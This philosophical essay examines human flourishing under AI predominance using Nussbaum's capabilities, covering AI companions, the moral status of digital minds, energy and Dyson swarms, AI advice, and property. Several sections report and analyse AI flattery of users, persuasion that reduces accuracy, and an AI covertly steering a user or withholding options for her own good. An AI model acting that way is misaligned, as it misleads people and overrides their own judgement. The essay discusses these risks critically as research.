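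Friendship with an AI also depends on whoever can change the AI. When the company behind Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users' posts on Reddit became sadder, and more of them described the total loss of their companion's personality. In a survey that De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and to mourn only a pet more. Human friends change and leave too, but nobody can rewrite them overnight. If a person's closest friend was an AI, that friendship would therefore be favour-dependent unless the AI had some protection of its own.

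### Equal to whom?

Relying on volunteers, as the woman in Sen's example does, might undermine the social bases of self-respect that the second half of affiliation requires. It also matters whom a person has to be equal to. Nussbaum writes only of a worth equal to that of "others", which most naturally means other people, because the kinds of discrimination she goes on to mention, such as those based on race, sex and caste, all divide humans from one another.

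Other parts of Nussbaum's theory are less clear about this. Equal political entitlements require having human parents and being capable of some active striving, which excludes AI systems, however clever. But she also says that all agents have equal dignity, and a digital mind that pursued its own aims would seem to be an agent. She extends her approach to animals too, with a dignity appropriate to each species. AI rulers could apply that idea to humans, giving them everything appropriate to *Homo sapiens*, including concerts and long walks, without regarding them as equals.

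### Whether some minds could count for more

Super-beneficiaries wouldn't have higher moral status than humans merely because they get more out of the same resources. A hospital with one dose of a life-saving drug might give it to a young patient because the young patient has more to gain. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) uses a case like this to show that two beings can have equal moral status without a right to equal treatment.

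A "super-patient" would be harder for humans to live with as equals. This is a being with superhuman moral status, whose interests count for more even when they are no stronger. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, as Shulman and Bostrom report, holds that the weight of an interest depends on the status of whoever has it. Put roughly,

moral weight = strength of the interest × status of the being.

Suppose a human has a status of 1 and a digital mind has a status of 5. If both were in equally bad pain, the digital mind's pain would count five times as much, and anyone who could relieve only one of them ought to help the digital mind.

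The case for super-patients starts from a comparison with animals. Most people think a human life matters more than a mouse's, and if asked why, they mention abilities such as self-awareness, long-term planning or moral reasoning. A digital mind could exceed any human in all of these. If having more of these abilities puts humans above mice, it isn't obvious why it wouldn't also put the digital mind above humans.

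Those who believe in full moral status reply that a being either has the abilities needed to be owed full respect or lacks them, and that extra ability adds nothing. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared this to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. People have a reason to hold this view even without AI, because humans differ in how well they plan and reason, and if status rose with ability, clever people would outrank the rest. Nussbaum explicitly rejects making people's entitlements proportional to their innate intelligence. If anything, she wants people who need more help to get more.

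Someone who thinks moral status comes in degrees could answer that the differences between humans are small compared with the gap between any human and a superintelligence, so we can ignore those differences and still take the gap seriously. Shulman and Bostrom also find it a little suspicious that human-sized minds would happen to yield the most moral status for the resources they use. But the entry-requirement view doesn't have to set the requirement exactly at the human level. If the requirement is some active striving, as in Nussbaum's theory, nearly all humans meet it easily, and so would many digital minds.

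It is harder to rule out a second circle inside the first. A mouse can't understand what people think makes a human life special, and we might be equally unable to understand some further quality in a superintelligence. But anyone could use the same argument to claim a higher status on grounds nobody else could check, and people have made such claims about themselves before. Kagan's view may be right, but a digital mind's greater intelligence wouldn't be enough to establish it.

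Bostrom and Shulman describe Mary Anne Warren's view that pets and human babies have a higher status than their own abilities would give them, because of their relationships with beings of higher status. Humans might likewise gain a little status if superior AIs were attached to them. But that status might disappear with the attachment, so people would still depend on the AIs' favour.

Kagan suggests that a baby's status is higher because of what it can become. If ordinary people regularly grew into superminds, by enhancing their brains or moving into computers, a human child might have a great deal of this potential. It wouldn't be enough for the change to be technically possible. Bostrom and Shulman remark that a boulder doesn't gain status just because someone could turn it into a superintelligence. Such potential would also do little to raise the old man's status if he wanted to stay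 as he was.

### Pensioners, rhinos and the Royal Family

Humans might keep special privileges whatever their moral status. Shulman and Bostrom defend such an arrangement by observing that people commonly think it acceptable to protect minorities who are expensive to support, "such as the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinos, and the British Royal Family". The comparison supports their modest claim that protecting such groups is permissible, but these groups have very different kinds of security.

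Old people in a democracy can vote, own property and take the pension office to court. Most younger voters also expect to be old one day, so pensions don't depend on their kindness alone.

Disabled people have standing too in many countries, though they and their families often had to fight for it. Nussbaum recalls the court cases that opened public schools to children with severe cognitive disabilities. She also wants a surrogate to vote on behalf of anyone who can't choose how to vote. Standing doesn't require a person to match others in ability, which is encouraging for humans among superintelligences. But a disabled person's surrogate is another human, who can usually understand what the officials are doing. A human speaking for humanity might not be able to understand what the AI systems are doing, and an AI speaking for humanity would itself need watching.

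The rhinos have only protection. Rangers guard them with rifles, and on some reserves vets saw off their horns so that poachers have less reason to kill them. This may well be good for the rhinos, but they have no say in it and can't object when the money runs out. Conservation groups can sometimes go to court for them, but a rhino's interests get a hearing only if some humans happen to care.

The royals would still be citizens if Parliament abolished the monarchy, so their position doesn't rest on favour alone. Greece abolished its monarchy in the 1970s, and two decades later it passed a law taking the former royal family's estates. The former king could still sue, and the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had violated his right to property. In 2002 it awarded him and two relatives more than 13 million euros. Humans under AI could live like the royals for centuries and still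 have the legal position of the rhinos. If they then lost their privileges, they would have no similar legal standing to fall back on unless they had already been given it.

AI systems might have a selfish reason to support protection for humans, just as a healthy thirty-year-old has one to support pensions. Digital minds needn't age, but they can become obsolete, and Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase older ones and replace them with better versions. A mind that expected this would have reason to support a rule that protected anyone obsolete, including humans. But it might prefer a rule that covered only obsolete machines, just as most countries do far more for their own citizens than for poorer foreigners.

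### Whether equality among humans is enough

Perhaps people need equality only with one another. Nobody feels humiliated that a calculator is better at arithmetic, and religious people have for centuries believed in an infinitely greater God without losing their self-respect. Many have even based human equality on that belief, because the difference between a king and a beggar is tiny compared with the difference between either of them and God. Living under AI might similarly make the differences between people seem small. AI systems could also enforce rules against discrimination more evenly than human officials do, although they couldn't make the old man's neighbours think well of him.

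This is a good reply as long as the superior beings stay out of people's daily affairs. In England in 1800, for example, wives had much the same legal position as each other, but a married woman normally couldn't own goods or sue in her own name. Being equal to other wives didn't make her equal to the husband she had to live with.

AI systems that ran the clinics, schools and courts would deal with people every day. They would also be the government, or the nearest thing to one, and Nussbaum uses the penny example to illustrate the rule that governments must not make respect optional. So AI systems belong among the "others" whose treatment of people counts, whether or not anyone thinks of them as fellow citizens.

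AIs could respect humans without believing them equally clever. A judge can respect a litigant who barely finished school by listening to the argument, giving reasons for the ruling, and changing the ruling if the argument is good. Politeness alone would take an AI no effort and wouldn't be much evidence of respect. A child may be insulted to learn that an adult always lets them win at draughts, even if the adult means well.

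Engineers might try to build respect for humans into AI systems from the start. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating new minds that reliably uphold human rights and privileges, but they worry that it might be objectionable to engineer a mind's preferences to ensure its consent. Built-in respect could still mean something to the humans who receive it, though some might doubt that. Parents also teach their children to respect others, and we don't usually think less of the respect for that reason. If built-in respect really was reliable, the AI couldn't easily drop it. An AI that was free to change its mind might be just as courteous, but it could choose to stop respecting humans, and they would have no say in that choice.

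## Living in relation to other species

Humans have long been stronger and cleverer than other animals and have controlled where they live, and AI systems would have roughly the same position over humans. The eighth capability on Nussbaum's list is being able to live with concern for, and in relation to, animals, plants and the natural world. Neither Nussbaum's wording nor the paraphrase in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* mentions owning any of them, and property comes separately, under the tenth item. So someone who never owns land can still have this capability if, for example, there are herons on a river they are allowed to visit.

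This capability depends on other species surviving. An advanced enough economy could grow food in tanks and house everyone under lamps, so humans could live in comfort and good health on a planet where nearly everything else had died, but they would lose this capability almost completely. To secure it, a provider would have to sustain a biosphere as well as a human population.

### Light, heat and land

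Clamons estimates that wild land plants absorb about 120,000 gigawatts of sunlight and ocean plankton about as much again, which together is less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. Life also depends on the light it doesn't absorb, which keeps the oceans liquid and drives the wind and rain. A living Earth therefore needs roughly the sunlight it gets now, which is still a minute share of the Sun's output.

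Waste heat sets a tighter limit. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming it causes:

warming ÷ present temperature = (1 + 4Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S))^¼ − 1

Here Q is the waste heat per square metre of the planet's surface, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (about 1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the fraction of sunlight that Earth reflects (about 0.3). Temperature is measured in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero, and is now about 288. Q is now only 0.04 watts, compared with 2.7 watts of heating from the greenhouse gases people have added. To warm the planet by three degrees, Q would have to reach about 10 watts, or 250 times today's energy use.

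That would allow 8.2 billion people about 600 kilowatts each, enough to live comfortably. But AI industry on Earth would have to share that allowance. If the world's energy use grew at AI's recent rate of 15% a year, it would use up the allowance in about 40 years. At 1% a year it would take about 550 years, and Balbi and Lingam find that Earth could become uninhabitable within about a thousand. Nachtrieb and Smith stress that more efficient machines don't remove the limit.

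Solar panels on the ground warm the planet less than reactors do, since most of the light they absorb would have turned into heat there anyway, but they need land. By Clamons's figures, panels that met the world's present electricity demand would absorb about 18,000 gigawatts. At an average of 180 watts of sunlight per square metre, they would cover about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Generating a thousand times as much electricity would take two thirds of Earth's land. An AI could perhaps build new living space elsewhere in the solar system, but it couldn't move an ecosystem the size of the Pacific there.

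AI already competes for land. Scientific American reports that local officials have begun to object to data centres that take up land, strain power grids and use large amounts of cooling water. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) examines several companies' plans to put them in orbit, where sunlight is stronger and steadier and permits are less of an obstacle. A very large AI economy would have even more reason to move to space, because machines there can shed heat without warming a planet. The risk to forests might therefore be greatest early on, when AI systems are already powerful but most of their hardware is still on Earth. Some of today's pressure to move also comes from officials who can refuse permits, and a preserved humanity might have no such officials.

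### Collectors around the Sun

Moving industry into space could bring a worse danger to the herons. A Dyson swarm is a large number of separate solar collectors orbiting a star. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate how fast automated machines could build one by taking apart the planet Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. They assume that the collectors deliver a third of the energy they catch, that a tenth of this goes into throwing material off the planet, that half the material is usable, and that each load takes five years to become a working collector in the right orbit. The process grows exponentially because new collectors power more digging. On these assumptions, the machines use up Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of it in the last four years.

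Armstrong and Sandberg wanted the energy to launch probes at other galaxies, but the collectors would also block sunlight from reaching Earth. Half of Mercury, spread about half a millimetre thick, would cover an entire sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. Earth lies outside that sphere, and would lose sunlight in proportion to the share of the sphere that the collectors covered. Given the exponential growth and the five-year delay, people on Earth would notice little for about three decades, then lose most of their daylight within about five years, and plants would stop growing long before the oceans froze.

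The timetable for dismantling Mercury may be too fast. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman calculates that if the Sun's whole output went into Mercury as heat, the surface would reach about 97,000 degrees, while the most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000. By this calculation, heat would begin to hinder the work after about two decades, and cooling would add anything from decades to millennia. Armstrong and Sandberg think the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works, and builders might avoid the problem by using thinner collectors or mining asteroids. A delay would give life on Earth more warning but would not prevent the eventual loss of sunlight.

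An AI that cared about Earth could leave a gap in the swarm. The gap would have to be much wider than Earth, because Earth receives light from the whole face of the Sun, and at Mercury's distance that beam is about 860,000 kilometres across. Leaving a band of this width open all the way round, so that Earth had full daylight throughout the year, would remove about 0.7% of the swarm. If each collector instead turned edge-on whenever it crossed the beam, the loss would fall to about one part in 70,000. Both losses look tolerable, though each is far more light than Earth receives. The second method would also require the collectors to keep turning aside forever.

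Collectors farther out than Earth wouldn't block its sunlight, but they would send heat back. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that a sphere of solar cells could stay cool enough to work and still let life persist on Earth only if it reached beyond Earth's orbit. Even then, a complete sphere would warm Earth by 140 degrees, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. A partial one, at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, would warm Earth by less than three degrees and generate 4% of the Sun's power, nearly 800 billion times what humanity uses now. An AI that stopped there would still have plenty of energy. But it would have to stop there, and a warming of almost three degrees would be hard on many species.

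### A forest that machines look after

If the AI preserves and manages the biosphere, much of what people do with other species would carry on as before. People could still keep dogs, grow beans, feed finches and walk in the forest. A dog might even give its owner something that an AI companion couldn't, since the dog would really need its owner.

In *Designing Autonomy*, Cantrell, Martin and Ellis (2017) ask whether a deep-learning system could sustain wild places without direct human intervention. According to the Harvard University Center for the Environment's *Artificial Intelligence*, they imagine a "wildness creator" that people would build and then leave to develop its own strategies. It might block artificial light and noise, redirect streams, or send drones to cull invasive species.

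Whether such a forest would be wild is debatable. Fisher and a co-author argue that wild nature came from billions of years of evolution without human oversight, and that people are obliged to protect its autonomy. Weeding and watering by a machine is also a kind of oversight, even if no human directs it. Nussbaum thinks there is no wild left to protect. In a New York Review of Books essay that forms part of her book *Justice for Animals*, she argues that humans already control all land, so the only options are "types and degrees of stewardship". She describes a bird sanctuary outside Wellington, New Zealand, where high netting keeps out rats, rabbits and cats. The birds can leave, and they are safe inside because people control the space. By that standard, an AI could be a better steward than any park service.

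But people disagree about what a forest should be like, and greater knowledge doesn't settle every disagreement. Nussbaum regards the suffering of prey as a real problem, and advises against large-scale interference mainly because humans are too ignorant to foresee the results. An AI might be able to foresee them, and it could feed the wolves on meat grown without animals and limit the number of deer with contraceptives. Nussbaum, who wants people to keep looking for substitutes for predation, might approve if the wolves weren't frustrated. Fisher would presumably say that the forest had become a farm. In a world run by AI, the people who walk in the forest wouldn't be the ones to decide.

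If an AI had made wolves stop hunting, people might not even know that it was deliberate. *'New Wilderness' Requires Algorithmic Transparency* (2018), a reply to Cantrell and colleagues, argues for openness about how such systems work. The Harvard Graduate School of Design raises the possibility that machines might come to run conservation in ways humans can't understand, in which case publishing the algorithm wouldn't help much.

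### Duties without authority

In *They can think, feel pain, love. Isn't it time animals had rights?*, another extract from the book, Nussbaum (2023) argues that humanity as a whole has a "collective duty" to face and solve the problems it causes for animals. One reason is that humans dominate the land, the seas and the air. Another is that even someone who has never eaten factory-farmed meat has probably used throwaway plastic or lived where bears once roamed. So for Nussbaum, living in relation to animals brings obligations as well as the enjoyment of their company.

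Humans would not keep all of these duties under AI predominance. Nussbaum calls it callous for people who control and monitor a habitat to let the animals in it starve. If an AI controlled the habitat instead, the duty to prevent this would presumably pass to the AI. Humans would still be responsible for repairing the damage they had already done, because losing control doesn't cancel that responsibility, but they might no longer have the means to do it. Later generations, who did none of the damage, may not be responsible for it.

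Other duties would remain because people would still have some power over other species. *Listening to the Nonhuman World*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, observes that even the most marginalised human can uproot a weed or swat a mosquito. The old man would still have to feed his dog, and he ought to check the bonfire for hedgehogs before lighting it.

Protecting a species usually takes authority as well as concern. Nussbaum tells of a pair of rare piping plovers on a Chicago beach that lost three eggs to a skunk. The city's Park District, which had authority over the beach, put a stronger enclosure around the nest, and in July 2021 four chicks hatched, two of which grew up. If the new dam is going to drown the trees where the herons nest, the old man can count the nests and write to whoever will read his letters, but he can't move the dam.

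Many philosophers hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If so, the old man does nothing wrong when the trees go under, but that doesn't restore what he has lost. Similarly, a court may let a father see his daughter on Sundays but give him no say over her schooling or surgery. He isn't neglecting her, and he may love her as much as ever, but he can do less for her than a parent normally can.

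### Concern without control

One can reply that concern does not require control. In a conversation with Bendik-Keymer, Nussbaum describes emotions as a way of being in touch with good things outside ourselves that we don't control. Brennan, in *The Virtue of Wonder*, quotes Nussbaum's loving account of a house finch whose song she listens to through an online database. Nussbaum has no authority over the finch and doesn't need to be near it. Most people today have little more power over nature than that. A tenant with a window box can't decide the future of a forest, and it would be odd to conclude that her life falls below the minimum for human dignity.

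This seems right about a single tenant. But she lives in a city with a Park District, and she can call it about the plovers, join a bird charity, or vote for a council that will refuse the dam. Under AI rule, there might be no human anywhere who could put up the enclosure. People would then have lost a power they hold collectively, and that loss belongs mainly under the political half of the tenth item. The eighth item, as worded, would probably be met for as long as there was a living world to care about, but if nothing bound the AI to keep the sunlight coming, that world would last only as long as the AI chose.

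Some of the loss does belong under the eighth item, because caring for animals, like caring for people, takes practice. Nussbaum says in the same conversation that developing our humanity fully requires developing our capacities to care for nature and the animals in it. An AI could easily give people that practice by putting the old man and his neighbours in charge of a valley, with its streams and its deer. If it stepped in whenever a species was in trouble, the AI would really be the one looking after the animals. If it stayed out, the neighbours would have real responsibility, but sooner or later they would harm the deer through a mistake that the AI could have prevented. On Nussbaum's view, each deer matters for its own sake, regardless of what the neighbours learned from the mistake.

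## Practical reason

Practical reason, the sixth item on Nussbaum's list, is the ability to form an idea of what is good and reflect critically on how to plan one's life around it. It requires a mind trained to reflect, and even an heir with every opportunity may never have learned to ask what their opportunities are for. It also requires real alternatives to choose from, since a prisoner serving a life sentence may reflect superbly and still have almost nothing to plan. Finally, the success of a person's plans must depend at least partly on what that person does.

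### More alternatives, and plans that may not matter

People would probably have more lives to choose from under AI. They now give up most of the lives they can imagine because they lack money, have a sick parent, or need to pick a trade at eighteen. A woman with secure provision and a very long life could spend ten years on pottery and, if she turned out to be bad at it, ten on the history of Peru. A few plans would no longer be possible, such as becoming the surgeon a town relies on or the parent whose wages support the family, and some people would mind that a great deal.

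Easy second chances also make planning less pressing. A student who has to borrow heavily to become a vet has good reason to think hard about whether she wants to be one, but someone who can always start again may drift. She can still think about what she wants to do, so she still has the capability, but she has lost one of the most common reasons for using it.

Private plans would still make a difference. Whether an old man learns Greek depends mostly on his own effort, though he may have no influence over whether a dam is built. Nussbaum's wording concerns the planning of one's own life, so a man whose idea of the good is his family, his faith and a garden could have this capability in full. A woman who believes her life's purpose is to change the inheritance laws could plan carefully too, but AI systems would decide whether her plan had any effect. Reformers have always been likely to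 fail, but she might not improve her chances even by doing the work well.

Someone might also conclude that humans ought not to live under machines at all. Holding this belief needs no resources, but people who wanted to live by it would need land, tools and seed that the AI systems agreed to leave alone. Their plan would therefore be among those most dependent on the AI rulers' favour, and it is also the one the rulers would have most reason to discourage.

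### From moral agents to moral patients

It is harder to predict whether people would go on reflecting if a better adviser was always at hand. Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, expects them to do much less of it. A moral agent can take responsibility for what it does. A moral patient can suffer harm and has claims on others, but receives its well-being from them and doesn't pursue moral goals of its own. Adult humans are both, and Danaher accepts that no robot can take away their status as agents. His claim is that agency resembles a muscle, which people can have and still allow to waste. The argument runs:

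1. Anything that suppresses our moral agency, and makes us behave more like moral patients, threatens some of the foundational values of our civilisation.
2. There is good reason to think that trends in robotics and AI will do this.
3. So there is good reason to think that those trends threaten these values.

Danaher gives three reasons for the premise about values. The ancient Greek tradition of virtue ethics holds that a good life consists in developing traits such as courage and honesty, which only agents can do. Liberal states restrict coercion because they presume that citizens can direct their own lives. And much moral progress has consisted in recognising the agency of people who had been denied it, such as slaves and women. The point about liberal states is especially worrying for a humanity under guardians, because if people seldom used their liberties, the guardians might decide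 that people didn't need them.

To support the premise about trends, Danaher has to show that people would lose nearly all their outlets for agency, because losing one can be harmless. A driverless car takes away the chance to drive considerately but gives the passenger time to do something better. He therefore examines work, government and personal life. Many people provide for others and develop virtues through work, and a basic income would replace their wages but not these outlets. In government, an official is only a "rubber stamp" if they refuse someone welfare because an algorithm flagged possible fraud and they can't understand why it did so. In personal life, people already let software match them with partners and persuade them to exercise.

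In a world of AI predominance, people by definition have almost no outlets for agency in work or government. Whether they would become moral patients therefore depends on their personal lives, where Danaher's argument is weakest.

In *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, Chan (2020) makes two objections to Danaher. The first is that robots able to replace every worker could also replace soldiers, and might attack people instead of looking after them, in which case fighting them would require plenty of moral agency. This doesn't apply to a humanity that AI keeps safe and well supplied. The second is that Danaher shows only that people would be tempted to rely too much on AI assistants, not that most would give in.

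Chan supports this with Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. Many readers say they wouldn't plug in, because they want to live their own lives and to be a certain kind of person. Chan thinks that, for the same reasons, many people would refuse to let an assistant run their lives. He grants that they might give in when the time came, but says it is up to Danaher to show that they would.

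The comparison with Nozick's experience machine is weaker than it looks, because the machine offers only the experience of success, while a good adviser might help you succeed. Nozick also asks for a single decision about a whole life. People take up an assistant one small question at a time, starting with which train to catch or how to word an apology, so they never have to decide whether to hand over a whole life.

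### What people do with the advisers they have

Since Chan wrote, hundreds of millions of people have begun to use AI assistants, and researchers can study what they ask. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, of which about 639,000 remained after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Most of the questions were about health, careers, relationships or money. Of those asking, 22% mentioned also turning to family, friends, professionals or other sources. Researchers can't tell from the transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

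People can ask an AI for advice without giving up their own judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often they do give it up. They had AI classifiers rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three kinds of case: the AI might distort someone's picture of reality, people delegated moral judgements to it, or they delegated decisions and actions that depended on their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations about relationships or lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of these, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some people consulted the AI before almost everything they did, even asking whether to shower or eat first.

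These rates measure risk. Signs that people had actually taken on a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues regard such figures as a lower bound, because someone who regrets a decision a year later is unlikely to return to the same chat and mention it. In a separate sample of conversations that users chose to rate, risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause might be a change in the models, in what people felt able to confide, or in who left ratings.

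For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed its advice, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed its suggestions about hobbies. People followed advice with serious consequences more than 60% of the time, about as often as trivial advice. After those weeks, the people who had discussed personal matters were no better off than the hobby group.

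The result is less alarming than it sounds, because people reported their own behaviour and someone can follow advice after careful thought. It is more troubling that they didn't become noticeably warier as the stakes rose, when one would expect a reflective person to slow down.

So far the evidence favours Chan, since only a small minority of people who use AI give up their judgement. However, these studies only cover AI systems from April 2026 or earlier. In two studies described in *When AI Gives Advice*, experts already ranked AI answers above the most popular human answers on Reddit. People have less reason to ignore an adviser as it improves, and under AI predominance their advisers would nearly always be right.

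### Reasons good enough to persuade anyone

People pay attention to reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. That is reassuring today, but a sufficiently capable AI could give an excellent justification for anything, including bad advice.

Experiments on persuasion suggest this is a real concern. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Personal details mattered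 less in this study. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Both experiments set out to change people's minds, but an AI can also change what people want when nobody intends it to. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment in which access to a health chatbot changed what patients asked their doctors for. The patients presumably experienced the new requests as their own. Those with access were also less satisfied overall and less inclined to follow medical advice. The paper attributes the direction of these changes to the defensive caution that developers had trained into the chatbot, and warns that a developer's aims may differ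 from the health system's.

### A daughter's decision

Suppose the old man's second wife dies, and his daughter wonders whether to move across the country to live near him. Her partner doesn't want to come. She asks an AI that has known all three of them for years.

The AI could begin by telling her two things she doesn't know: the neighbour's evening visits are becoming rarer, and most people who moved in similar circumstances found the first winter hard. It might add that she hasn't asked her father whether he wants her there. This supports her practical reason, even though she didn't ask for it. Stanford's business school describes a similar pattern in financial advice, where 83% of AI answers mentioned keeping cash available although only 6% of users had brought it up. Raising a neglected consideration is part of an adviser's job, provided the person can recognise it as a consideration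 and reject it.

Next she might ask whether her partner is being selfish. Current chatbots handle such questions poorly because they hear one side and tend to agree with it. Anthropic found this flattery in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations asking for guidance. In experiments that Stanford (2026) reports, agreeable answers left people surer that they were right and less empathetic, yet people still preferred them. An AI that also knew the partner well could avoid this mistake. But more facts wouldn't settle how much she owes her father compared with her partner. If the AI simply told her, she would be adopting its priorities instead of working out her own.

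Finally, it could write the message to her partner. Programmers already divide their work with AI roughly this way. Anthropic reports that in coding sessions, people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. That works well for software, since few people care how the code gets written, but in a family, how you tell someone something is part of what you do to them. Some people in Sharma and colleagues' data sent AI-drafted messages and immediately regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own.

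Sharma and colleagues ask whether a person's beliefs are accurate, and whether her judgements and actions fit her own values. They don't think deference is harmful in itself. Suppose the AI could predict exactly what the daughter would decide after a month of thought, and told her on the first evening. Her beliefs would be true and her action would fit her values, so by their test she would have lost nothing. She might also seem to have the indirect liberty of Sen's unconscious patient, whose doctors do what the patient would have chosen.

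But the patient had a settled view for the doctors to follow, while the daughter would form hers during the month of thought. The prediction would give her the conclusion without the reasons, which she would want when her partner asked for them or when the first winter went badly. She would still have the capability if she could have taken the month and chose not to. But a person who always took the answer on the first evening would probably lose the ability, as other unused skills fade.

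### Guidance for a person's own good

The AI might instead decide that the daughter would be happier staying where she is, and steer her towards that. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) discuss when such steering would be acceptable. The group, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, wants developers to build AI that actively helps people flourish, whereas most safety work only tries to prevent harm. They argue that giving people what they prefer isn't enough, because people may prefer flattery to the truth or a quick answer to real understanding.

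Laukkonen and colleagues know that this invites paternalism, so they distinguish guidance that a person has authorised from guidance that someone imposes. A man might tell his assistant on Monday to refuse if he orders whisky after nine in the evening. When it refuses on Friday, it overrides what he wants at that moment in favour of an aim he chose himself. If the assistant had made the same rule on its own, it would be treating him as a ward. It is harder to say what the assistant should do if he declares on Friday that he has thought it over and the rule was a mistake. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when a system may resist someone's stated preferences, and who has the standing to define flourishing.

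Companies already mildly override some preferences. People like agreeable chatbots, yet Anthropic trained its models to be less agreeable about relationships, and measured about half as much flattery in Claude Opus 4.7 as in the previous version. Hardly anyone would call this an imposition, because a less agreeable chatbot doesn't take away any of the user's options. An AI that chose which job offers or old friends the daughter heard about would take options away, and she might never find out.

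A superhuman adviser would also weaken one of the best-known arguments against paternalism. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people know their own circumstances far better than society does, so society usually interferes in the wrong place. An AI that had watched over the old man for forty years might know his interests better than he does. But Mill also argued that people develop judgement only by using it, and compared it to a muscle, much as Danaher does. This argument applies just as well to an adviser that is always right, and perhaps more so, since people get some practice from correcting a fallible one.

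Laukkonen and colleagues suggest judging an AI partly by whether people can later do the task, or at least supervise it, without help. They also argue that any central attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism, because knowledge of what suits people is spread among them. They propose that many different organizations shape the values of AI systems and that people choose among the results.

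That plan is sensible in a world where people can still set up such bodies. In the old man's world, something would have to prevent the AI systems from taking the choice away. If a single system ran all the advisers, choosing among them would be like choosing among newspapers with the same owner. Most people would also probably ask an AI which kind of guidance to authorise.

### Whether contentment is endorsement

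If people lived this way for generations and were happy with it, their preference might be what philosophers call adaptive, meaning that they had come to want only what they could get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster took the idea from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and concludes that they are sour. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her life. The men there earned more and could rise to better jobs, but Jayamma didn't protest because she took this to be how things were.

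People who have always had an AI to guide them could be content for the same reason. Asking them if they are satisfied wouldn't settle it. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations more favourably than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but much less favourably when the conversations had led them to act in ways they regretted. Users marked conversations down for the mistakes they had noticed, and a person who has lost the habit of questioning their life will notice few.

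To endorse a life, and not just be content with it, a person would have to understand how the guidance works and how it has shaped them, have some idea of what living without it is like, and be able to leave without losing too much. The Amish are a partial example. They baptise people only when they are old enough to choose, and most of their children still join the church. That choice is better evidence of endorsement than the contentment of people who never had to decide. The evidence is imperfect, because Amish schooling normally ends after the eighth grade, and those who leave after baptism may lose much of their contact with their families.

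Nussbaum's approach avoids paternalism because it requires only that people remain able to live differently. A woman who is happy to let an AI plan her days can go on doing so, provided that she could stop, that she knows she could, and that there are people living otherwise whom she could visit. A stricter standard may seem unfair, since nobody chooses their mother tongue or their first ideas about God, and people can hold inherited values wholeheartedly. It can also be insulting to tell contented adults that they don't really want the lives they have, and someone who said this and then took their advisers away would be a paternalist too.

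An AI skilled enough at persuasion could also talk people into endorsing the arrangement, using good arguments and leaving them apparently convinced by their own reflection. People would therefore need to do some of their thinking away from the AI, with friends, with old books, or with those who had turned the arrangement down. The old man, if he is among the first to live like this, can compare it with his earlier life. He remembers arguing with his first wife about whether to emigrate, with nobody to tell them who was right. If he says he prefers things as they are now, that is much stronger evidence than his granddaughter saying the same.

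## Property and work

The material half of Nussbaum's tenth capability requires that people be able to hold property, have the same property rights as others, be free to seek a job on the same terms as others, be free from unwarranted searches and seizures, and do work that uses their reason and brings mutual recognition among fellow workers. Abundance helps people hold property but does very little to give them that kind of work. The old man might own his house, a garden and a fund worth millions, and still have no work that anyone would pay him for.

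### Growing rich without working

When machines take over people's work, income shifts from workers to the machines' owners. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a human can. Humans own nearly all factories and data centres today. Someone with $10,000 in a stock market index fund would own a tiny share of an economy that might grow a thousandfold, and would only have to keep the investment.

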